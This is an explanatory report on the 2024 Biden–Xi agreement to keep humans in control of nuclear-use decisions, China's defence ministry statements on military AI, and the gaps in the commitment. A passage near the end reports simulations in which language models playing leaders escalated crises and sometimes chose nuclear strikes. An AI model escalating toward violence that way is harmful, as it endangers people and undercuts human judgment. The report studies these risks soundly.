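# China's Ministry of National Defense and the 2024 Biden–Xi agreement on human control of nuclear decisions

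## What did Biden and Xi agree in Lima, and how did they get there?

On 16 November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They met for about 90 minutes in Lima, Peru, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, two months before Donald Trump returned to office. They signed no joint text. Each government published a readout, a summary of the meeting in its own words. In the American readout, the White House wrote that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This report refers to that sentence as the Lima commitment.

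The sentences before and after the commitment mention artificial intelligence, although the commitment itself does not. In the sentence before, the White House recorded that the leaders wanted to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety. The sentence after gives their view that both countries should "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner." This placement makes the commitment a statement about AI, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it that way to reporters the same day.

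### Some terms

Nuclear command, control and communications, usually shortened to NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the orders. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, has a list of five functions for it:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is
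- adapting nuclear plans to the situation
- connecting leaders in a conference so that they can decide
- receiving and carrying out the president's orders
- managing and directing the forces

AI could be used in parts of nuclear operations other than the decision to use a weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* gives the example of early warning, where software could sift large volumes of satellite and radar data and give leaders more time. The federation also warns that if AI became good at finding and tracking another country's nuclear forces, that country might build more weapons because it doubted it could strike back after an attack.

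A human is "in the loop" when a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. "Meaningful human control" is a more demanding and more disputed standard, which requires that the person have enough information, time and authority for the approval to be a real decision. Governments use all three phrases without a shared definition of any of them, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025).

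China also has a no-first-use policy, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. A state could keep that promise and still break the Lima commitment, or the reverse, because the Lima commitment is about who decides to use the weapons rather than when they may be used. The United States has not promised no first use. The Department of Defense rejected such a policy in its 2022 review because competitors were fielding non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage.

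China's Ministry of National Defense (MND) speaks publicly for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces, but does not command it. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the PLA, including the force that operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The Lima commitment therefore came from the head of the Chinese chain of command, and American accounts of it describe no role for the ministry in the negotiations. The ministry appears once in the lead-up to Lima, on 31 May 2024, when the defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, met US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin in Singapore. US officials confirmed that nuclear concerns were on the agenda.

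### The American principle

The United States had adopted the principle at least two years before Lima. In its October 2022 review, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch, in which the department also gives assurances that US missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that a president would have time to deliberate. Elsewhere in the review, the department complained that it had made little progress with China on strategic dialogue and asked that future talks include both military and diplomatic officials from each side.

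Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment. In February 2023 the State Department put the three countries' wording into a draft declaration on responsible military use of AI, which it hoped many states would endorse. It had removed the wording by November. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the clause, but the subject needed "much more discussion" and she did not want it to become a stumbling block (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China*, 2023). By November, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

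That same month Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California. The *South China Morning Post* had reported, citing unnamed sources, that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads, but they agreed only that their experts would meet to discuss the risks of AI. Several analysts interviewed by Breaking Defense still expected a nuclear pledge to come first, if any pledge came. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit", since nobody wants AI in control of nuclear weapons. But Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought the two sides might not be ready for a formal agreement. He noted that China often resists endorsing "responsible" practices because it regards responsibility as a politically loaded idea with no objective meaning.

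On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department's arms control bureau publicly urged China and Russia to match declarations by the United States and its allies that only humans, not AI, would control nuclear weapons (Torode 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*, Reuters). He told reporters that the United States "would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI" and that he would welcome "a similar statement" from China and Russia (Fox News, *State Department wants China, Russia declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*).

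### Geneva and Seoul

The expert meeting that the presidents had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) gives the make-up of both delegations.

| Side | Bodies named in the American statement |
|---|---|
| United States | White House; Department of State; Department of Commerce |
| China | Communist Party Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission; Ministry of Foreign Affairs; National Development and Reform Commission; Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Cyberspace Administration of China |

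Neither defence ministry is on the list. This suggests that China's ministry did not attend, but the American statement introduces the Chinese bodies with "including", so others may have attended. Both governments seem to have treated the meeting as one about technology and diplomacy. The statement does not mention nuclear weapons, and the day before the talks a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. The Americans raised what they called Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese, according to press reports, criticised US limits on exports of computer hardware.

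Anyone hoping that China would adopt the principle had a setback in September 2024. Officials from nearly 100 countries, including China, met in Seoul for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" of twenty paragraphs. In the fifth, REAIM (2024) called it especially crucial that humans stay in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment." South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states in support, but China did not sign. Russia was absent because the hosts had not invited it, owing to its invasion of Ukraine.

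AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) has a stark headline, but China's reasons for refusing are unclear. China gave none in that report, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer a request for comment. The nuclear clause was half of one paragraph in a document that also covered international law, data governance, testing and help for developing countries, so China may have objected to something else. Zhao's remark about the word "responsible", which was in the summit's name, suggests one possible objection.

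The nuclear clause in the Seoul text repeats, word for word, the American, British and French formula that the State Department had dropped from its own declaration the year before. It is also broader than the sentence Xi accepted two months later, because it extends to actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. China therefore did not simply reverse its Seoul position in Lima. It had not endorsed a long multilateral text containing an allied formula, and then it accepted a shorter sentence in a meeting between two presidents.

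### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October, three weeks before Lima, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. Press accounts often say it banned AI in nuclear launch decisions. For instance, Nover (2024) wrote in *China says no to AI-powered nukes* that the memorandum explicitly prohibited using AI to get around the existing launch procedures.

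The ban is in a companion document to Biden's memorandum. The memorandum required that military use of AI stay within "a responsible human chain of command and control" and told the Department of Energy to test whether AI models could worsen nuclear and radiological dangers. It also ordered a separate framework listing forbidden uses, which the White House released the same day as the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The last item on that list bars agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The wording is almost unchanged from the 2022 review, but the framework made the rule binding within the government. Liang (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* that agencies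 could seek waivers for some of the other restrictions but not for the prohibited uses.

In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The administration called Biden's memorandum outdated in an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The framework existed because NSM-25 had ordered it, so its nuclear rule is very probably no longer in force either. The public text of the new memorandum has a good deal about the chain of command but nothing about nuclear weapons, although Trump also ordered a classified annex. The Lima commitment did not depend on either of Biden's documents, so rescinding them did not withdraw it.

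### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

While the governments were making slow progress, American and Chinese experts had been discussing the same question in private for five years. This was a track-two dialogue, in which unofficial experts hold talks whose results may reach their governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in October 2019 with money from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy. The group had held 11 rounds by January 2025, when several participants described the work at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). It was still making proposals in 2026.

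Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue at Brookings, recalled that the organisers feared an arms race driven by misunderstanding. Their model was nuclear non-proliferation, in which the two leading powers had worked out norms that then spread. In the early rounds each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thought were among the group's most useful work. If each side believes that the other does not see the risks and is rushing ahead, each has a reason to skimp on its own safeguards. Each team could see from the memos that the other understood the technology.

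Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios for the group, some of which combined AI and nuclear use. She wrote them so that nobody could tell whether the country making the mistake was China or the United States. When the experts met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered that almost everyone kept coming back to the need for a human in the loop. The two sides also compiled a glossary of AI terms, which they published in August 2024. Dong Ting of Tsinghua said that when they discussed "meaningful human control", they were more interested in finding out why the two sides understood the phrase differently than in settling on one definition.

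At the Brookings event, Colin Kahl, who led the American team and had earlier been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, made a fairly modest claim about how much this work contributed to Lima. He said the experts had agreed on several points, including keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and he was proud that the two presidents had "endorsed this principle". Andrew Forrest, who funds the work through Minderoo, made a much stronger claim. He credited the glossary with the progress on human control of nuclear weapons and said the presidents had agreed to put a safe, human system in place, which is more than the readout contains.

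Kahl's version fits the evidence better. By May 2024 American officials were already publicly asking China for this kind of statement, so the dialogue was not needed to introduce the idea. It may have done more on the Chinese side, where Qian Xiao of Tsinghua said nearly 30 experts had contributed to the work. She argued that scholars should do preparatory work on subjects their governments were not yet ready to discuss directly. But she conceded that political tension had limited what the group could achieve, and none of the speakers described how its conclusions reached Xi or his advisers.

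### Sullivan's explanation and the reaction

When a reporter in Lima asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan said he was not suggesting that anyone was "imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons to artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He was concerned about the long-term risk that two large nuclear powers, both strong in AI, might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and human control was a straightforward proposition to start with.

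Another reporter brought up Seoul and asked whether China's position had changed. Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese and said only that the two countries now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside.

Observers found the step notable mainly because of who had taken it. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China was making the statement for the first time, and Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that it would be the first such declaration by the two countries together. The United States had already stated this position.

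The timing also mattered because talks on nuclear weapons had stalled by June 2024, according to *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024). At a meeting in November 2023, American officials had proposed notice of missile launches, a crisis hotline, and steps to avoid clashes in space. Jenkins told senators in May 2024 that China had given no substantive response to any of these proposals and had declined to schedule another meeting. Meanwhile, the Pentagon expected China's operational warheads to rise from about 500 to 1,000 by 2030. Nover called the Lima agreement "a big victory" for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear talks.

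The agreement did not reopen the stalled talks. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, the wider effort to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. He classed the Lima commitment as risk reduction and said he was not predicting further steps. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

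## How have China's government and defence ministry presented the agreement?

Within about a day of the Lima meeting, the Chinese government published several slightly different versions of the commitment through its foreign ministry and Xinhua, the state news agency. The Ministry of National Defense published none of them and has not named the commitment in any known statement. It does discuss human control of military AI, but for weapons in general. In 2026 it did so mainly when journalists asked about the American armed forces.

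### The Chinese accounts of Lima

Xinhua carried the main Chinese readout in a report from Lima by Han and Yang. The nuclear commitment is the last clause of a long sentence: 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, or "[they] should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence opens with the presidents' view that their countries had held a candid and constructive dialogue on AI governance (人工智能治理). It then covers the two countries' co-sponsorship of each other's UN resolutions on AI and the need for international cooperation.

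In the official English translation of China's readout, the nuclear point is a separate sentence. *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, has both governments' English texts on one page. In the Chinese text, Xi and Biden "stressed" the need for human control, and in the American text they "affirmed" it. The difference in verbs matters little. The bigger difference is that the Chinese text lacks the White House's two clauses on AI risks and on military AI.

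In *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and dated 17 November, the presidents "affirmed" human control of nuclear decisions, as they did in the American version. The same sentence also includes the need to "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain." The ministry's spokesperson offered the overview as extra background to the readout and listed the AI passage among the meeting's "common understandings."

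Xinhua also published a two-sentence item in English, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024). Xinhua wrote that the leaders wanted to maintain human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The phrase "instead of AI" is the news agency's interpretation and is in neither government's readout, but it shows that Chinese state media understood the sentence as one about AI, as Sullivan did.

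| Point | American readout | Main Chinese readout | Foreign ministry overview | English news item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with AI risks and improve safety | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cooperate internationally and promote AI for good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, adding "instead of AI" |
| Develop military AI prudently and responsibly | Yes | No | Yes | No |

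The gaps in the main readout probably do not reflect a disagreement. The foreign ministry supplied the missing points almost at once, and the clause on military AI was close to wording China had already used. A year before Lima, the defence ministry's spokesperson had called on major countries to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to AI in the military field. China evidently accepts the word "responsible" in its own phrasing, which makes it less likely that the word kept China from signing the Seoul text.

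Beijing placed the commitment under AI governance rather than nuclear arms control. The White House had done the same, but neither government's readout had a passage on nuclear arms control that could have included it. A year later, however, the Chinese government published a long document with separate chapters on the two subjects.

### The 2025 arms control white paper

That document was *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, the press office of China's cabinet. It was China's third white paper on arms control, after those of 1995 and 2005. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, the most striking change across the three is the range of subjects. The newest has a chapter on "emerging fields" such as outer space, cyberspace and AI.

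The Lima commitment does not appear in either chapter. On nuclear weapons, the State Council Information Office restates China's policies of no first use and of keeping only the minimum force that national security requires. It describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, and says that laws and technical safeguards prevent unauthorised or accidental launches. This describes a system in which people make the decision, but the office does not promise there to keep AI out of it.

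In the later chapter's section on military AI, the office states the general principle that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control so that they do not act without authorisation. It does not mention nuclear weapons there, although in the opening chapter it names AI among the technologies creating problems for strategic stability.

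The omission of Lima is noticeable because the office lists similar declarations. These include the June 1998 declaration by China and the United States that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other, and the January 2022 joint statement by the leaders of five nuclear-weapon states that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Lima commitment was more recent than either, and Xi had made it in person.

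A passage on reducing nuclear risks may help explain this. The office argues that no risk reduction measures suit every nuclear state, and it calls it hypocritical to ask for such measures while provoking confrontation. It wants nuclear states to give up first-use policies instead. Sullivan had classed the Lima commitment as risk reduction. Counting it among China's nuclear commitments would have given some credit to an American approach that Beijing rejects, whereas a statement about AI governance does not. This is only an inference, and the office may have seen no need to repeat one sentence from a meeting with Biden, who had since left office.

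### The defence ministry after Lima

China's Ministry of National Defense held its first monthly press conference after Lima on 28 November 2024. A journalist mentioned the meeting between Xi and Biden and asked how China saw the future of relations between the two militaries. The spokesperson, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, said that the two militaries had maintained some dialogue, asked the United States to take a "positive and rational view" of China's military growth, and hoped for a relationship without conflict or confrontation. The ministry's transcript, *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024), does not mention the Lima commitment or AI in nuclear decisions. Wu mentioned unmanned aircraft and vessels only as attractions at an air show.

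The defence ministry's silence on this occasion does not show that it opposed the commitment. Nobody had asked about it, and the foreign ministry had already given the official account. The subject may also have been outside the defence ministry's remit, since neither country's defence ministry was named in the delegations to the Geneva talks on AI.

The ministry's spokespeople have still not mentioned the commitment in answers where it would have fitted well. They take questions often, so they may have mentioned it elsewhere.

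The ministry has a fairly fixed set of assurances about nuclear weapons. Two weeks before the Lima meeting, Senior Colonel Zhang Xiaogang replied to an American assessment of China's growing arsenal by comparing the United States to someone who shines a flashlight on others and never on himself. In the exchange, which the ministry published as *国防部:美国在核问题上拿着手电筒只照别人不照自己*, he added that China would not use nuclear weapons first, kept its force at the minimum level and had no intention of joining an arms race.

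Zhang gave the same assurances in February 2026, when he rejected an American allegation that China had carried out a nuclear test explosion in June 2020. His answer, in the Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:美方是国际核秩序和全球战略稳定最大乱源* (2026), also covered China's moratorium on testing. Another spokesperson, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, repeated the assurances in June 2026 when a journalist asked about a Swedish research institute's report on the growth of China's arsenal, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). These assurances still do not include human control over the decision to launch.

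Spokespeople also had chances to mention the commitment in the autumn of 2026, when Xi and Trump met twice. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to the United States, a journalist asked about contacts between the two militaries. According to the transcript from China's Ministry of National Defense, *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), Senior Colonel Jiang Bin replied that China wanted to carry out what the presidents had agreed on military matters, but he did not say what they had agreed.

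In November Chen described the two militaries' fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication and prevention, held in Washington. In the Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), he said that they had discussed better communication and how to avoid misjudging each other. The group would be a natural place to discuss false alarms and machine errors, but Chen mentioned neither AI nor nuclear weapons. Two weeks later, after the presidents had met in Shenzhen, a journalist asked whether China would welcome a visit by the American defence secretary. In the ministry's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), Chen again spoke of stable military relations and the presidents' "important consensus", but gave no details.

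### The ministry on military AI

The ministry stated its position on AI in weapons before the Lima commitment. On 30 November 2023, two weeks after Biden and Xi met at Woodside, a journalist asked Wu about reports that the two countries might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI. According to the ministry's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), Wu replied that China took the risks of military AI seriously and opposed using an advantage in AI to harm other countries' sovereignty. He said China was ready to work with others on rules that would prevent the misuse of weapon systems and keep them "永远处于人类控制之下" (always under human control).

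Wu did not say whether a deal with the United States was possible. He offered to talk and did not criticise the United States by name. His answer was about weapon systems and did not mention nuclear weapons or the people who would order their use.

The ministry's best-known statement on the subject came on 11 March 2026 and had a very different tone. A journalist asked Jiang about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that US forces had relied heavily on AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) explained that the Pentagon had just blacklisted the AI company Anthropic for refusing to allow the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal warfare.

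Jiang's answer is in China's Ministry of National Defense's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, a text in Chinese and English. He objected to four things:

- applying AI to military purposes without restriction
- using it as a tool to violate other countries' sovereignty
- letting it influence decisions in war "excessively"
- giving algorithms power over life and death

He warned that these could weaken ethical restraint and accountability and lead to a loss of control over the technology, and that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator* might then come true. He said China believed that humans must remain in charge of military AI, and that it opposed the pursuit of "absolute military dominance" through new technology.

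Jiang's second and fourth objections are absolute, but the first and third are matters of degree. He did not say that AI should have no influence on decisions in war, and he did not say when its influence becomes excessive. The decision to use nuclear weapons would be the most obvious example of one to keep away from algorithms, but Jiang did not cite the sentence on human control of that decision that Xi had agreed to sixteen months earlier.

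The ministry's Chinese and English texts differ in small ways. In March 2026 only the English version had a clause requiring human control over all relevant weapon systems. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) put that clause in its opening sentence for foreign readers. The ministry has not consistently promised more abroad than at home, however, since in 2023 the Chinese text included the word "always" and the English did not.

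On 24 September 2026, at the same press conference where he discussed Xi's visit to the United States, Jiang took another question about the American military's extensive use of AI. According to Sina Finance's short news item *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026), he said that humans must lead in military applications of AI, and that weapon systems must always stay under human control and operate within international rules. He also said he hoped AI would promote shared prosperity and security. The item does not mention hegemony, sovereignty or *The Terminator*. Eight days earlier, at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, the defence minister, Dong Jun, had called for more dialogue as rivalry in AI and outer space grew, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow* (2026).

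### China at the United Nations

Chinese diplomats use nearly the same formula as the defence ministry. In 2025 China sent the United Nations its views on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, under a 2024 General Assembly resolution. The government lists five principles: prudence and responsibility, putting people first, AI for good, "agile" governance, and multilateralism. Under the second, humans always bear the final responsibility and must control the relevant weapon systems. The government also proposes a system for assessing and testing risks, with different rules for different kinds of AI.

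The submission gives a short history of China's contributions to the subject, citing a position paper the government submitted in 2021 to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. It doesn't mention the Lima agreement, although the government wrote the submission after the Lima meeting and on a closely related subject. The government may have thought a document for all UN members was the wrong place to mention a bilateral understanding with Washington.

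Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, spoke at informal UN discussions on military AI on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called the military use of AI an irreversible trend and said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". He also wanted the UN to play a role and every country to take part in making the rules. The summary does not mention the nuclear commitment.

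### Commentary from the PLA and from scholars

Military writers give a fuller idea of why the PLA wants AI, although they do not set policy. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) surveyed recent PLA commentary for the Asia Society, an American organisation. They found that Chinese writers treated AI as a core part of "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for war organised around data, algorithms and computing power. Several wanted AI to speed up the cycle in which a commander observes, judges, decides and acts, so that the PLA could move before its enemy.

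The same writers consistently asked for human control. Some warned against relying too much on automated decisions and described a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency make people stop trusting a system and, eventually, the commanders who use it. The ministry presents human control as a matter of ethics and international order, while these writers also make the more practical argument that it is necessary to preserve military authority. But they were asking for more autonomy as well as more supervision, and a faster decision cycle leaves a person less time to think.

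Civilian scholars in China write about AI mainly as a subject for cooperation with the United States. For example, *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) called the Geneva talks a cautious but meaningful step that made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. Sun works at Tsinghua University and was expressing a personal view.

### A consistent principle, or a way to criticise Washington?

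Between November 2023 and September 2026, the defence ministry, the State Council's press office and China's diplomats all called for human control over weapon systems in very similar words, which supports the view that China's position has been consistent. Wu made this call when a journalist asked about a possible agreement with the United States. The UN submission and the white paper were not replies to questions about American conduct, although the white paper contains many complaints about "a certain country".

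On the other side, both of the ministry's known statements on the subject in 2026 answered questions about the American military, and in March Jiang used the principle as part of an attack on American power. Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*, a commentary on Wu's 2023 answer, argues that China had been practising a kind of "strategic ambiguity". On this view, Beijing wanted to look peaceful and make its own autonomous weapons seem legitimate while trying to limit more advanced American ones. The commentary also says that many in China thought the United States promoted arms control for such weapons while building them, and might walk out of any treaty, and that Americans thought China had no interest in controls.

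Morris and colleagues go further and call Beijing's criticism hypocritical, because the PLA is developing AI for war and will almost certainly use it. This is a fair comment on Jiang's tone but too strong as a charge of inconsistency, because a military can use a great deal of AI and still keep people in control, as China says it intends to do. But the ministry has not explained how it applies the principle to the PLA. The nearest thing to an explanation is in the white paper, where the State Council's press office stresses the "necessity to establish" a quality control system and a way to respond to risks from military AI, but does not say whether either exists.

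Jiang's two answers in 2026 suggest that both readings are partly right. Jiang stated the same principle in March and September but criticised the United States only in March, and by September Xi was in the United States as a guest. Human control seems to be a settled part of China's declared policy, but how sharply the ministry uses it to criticise Washington seems to depend on the state of relations. Neither answer endorses the Lima commitment, because the ministry's principle applies to "relevant" weapon systems and the ministry has not said whether these include nuclear weapons.

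## What does the commitment cover, and what does it leave open?

The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi agreed should remain under human control. They did not define human control, name any system, keep AI out of the rest of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or give either country a way to verify the other's compliance.

### The wording

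Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain" human control. The word "maintain" suggests that both countries already had such control, so neither had to change anything. The Chinese readout requires no more on this point, though it differs from the American one in other ways.

Neither readout specifies which human must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States only the president can authorise nuclear use, and in China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission. But a leader could delegate that authority to a field commander without breaking the commitment, because the commander is also human. The presidents also set no minimum for how much time or information the person must have. The Chinese scholar Jiang Tianjiao wants to fill this gap with a shared definition of meaningful human control.

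The two governments may not mean the same thing by "human control". Saalman's 2026 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found China's definition unclear. American usage is inconsistent. The US government prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons, and in October 2023 a State Department advisory board urged it to resist "human control", which implies that a person supervises a weapon until it hits. American officials still use the term for nuclear weapons. Saalman thinks this inconsistency could cause difficulties over systems that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads.

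The Lima commitment refers only to "the decision to use" nuclear weapons and does not mention ending a nuclear war, raising alert levels or choosing targets in advance. The American pledge of 2022 is broader. It applies to actions that inform or carry out a president's decision, and to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, repeated that pledge to the Senate in March 2025, under Trump. Three months after Lima, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called for criteria on how and when to keep humans in the loop in all nuclear-related processes.

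Automatic retaliation is a hard case. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the argument that a system like the Soviet Union's Dead Hand can strengthen deterrence, because it helps a country retaliate even after a first strike has crippled its command network. If a leader switches on such a system during a crisis and it later fires by itself, one could say that a human made the decision when switching it on, or that a machine made it when it fired. The second reading fits the purpose of the commitment better, but the wording allows both.

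Compliance would be difficult to verify even if the presidents had provided for verification. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). There is no comparable measurement for AI systems, let alone for whether a person made a real decision.

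### A hypothetical false alarm

The following case is hypothetical and does not describe any country's actual system. It shows which parts of a nuclear decision the commitment covers.

1. During a crisis, a satellite detects several bright flashes over an enemy's missile fields. They are sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The commitment does not apply to sensors.
2. An AI system compares the flashes with recordings of earlier launches and classifies them as five missiles, with 96% confidence. The commitment does not apply, although this is where the mistake enters the system.
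3. A second AI system combines this result with a report that enemy bombers have left their bases. It estimates that the missiles will destroy the country's own silos in 25 minutes. The commitment does not apply to threat assessment.
4. Planning software ranks three responses. It puts an immediate launch above waiting for radar confirmation, because its designers gave a lot of weight to losing the silos. The commitment probably does not apply, since the software is only making a recommendation.
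5. The leader has eight minutes. An adviser reports the 96% figure and the first option on the list, and the leader approves a launch. The commitment applies here, and the country has kept it.
6. Software turns the approval into orders and sends them to the launch crews. The commitment probably does not apply, because the leader has already decided. It would apply if the software could send a launch order without the leader's approval.

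This country has started a nuclear war by mistake while keeping the Lima commitment. The decision was formally human because the leader could have refused. But the leader saw only a classification of the flashes, had no time to wait for the radar, and was given a ranking that made waiting look like the worse choice. If the country had a no-first-use policy, it has also broken that policy unintentionally, because nobody had attacked it.

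The American wording of 2022 would cover more of this case. It would also require a person in the loop when classifying the flashes and assessing the threat, because both steps would be critical to informing the president. An analyst might have noticed the clouds, but might also have accepted the classification, especially under time pressure.

The ranking in the fourth step would be especially worrying if a language model produced it. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments by other researchers in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) recounts a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. However, these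 were games, and Saalman does not report that either country uses a language model in its nuclear chain of command.

### Automation bias

The leader and the analyst in this example are both at risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. This bias can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that measured the first kind of error among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The experiment compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. Each participant had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

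On the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, though some participants may have done so because they were confident in their first answer.

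Rejecting a machine's correct output can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the system.

The results suggest that training helps, but they do not transfer easily to a nuclear crisis. The cadets faced no consequences for being wrong, and on the easier rounds they could check the aircraft against a guide. A president could not check satellite data that way. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review, which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People could therefore find it especially hard to doubt an early-warning system with a long record of accuracy when it was wrong.

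### AI in American and Chinese nuclear systems

How much this matters depends on where the two countries use AI. Saalman's study is the broadest public survey of the question, based on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. The evidence is much better for the United States, which publishes far more about its nuclear command system, but even the US evidence consists largely of plans.

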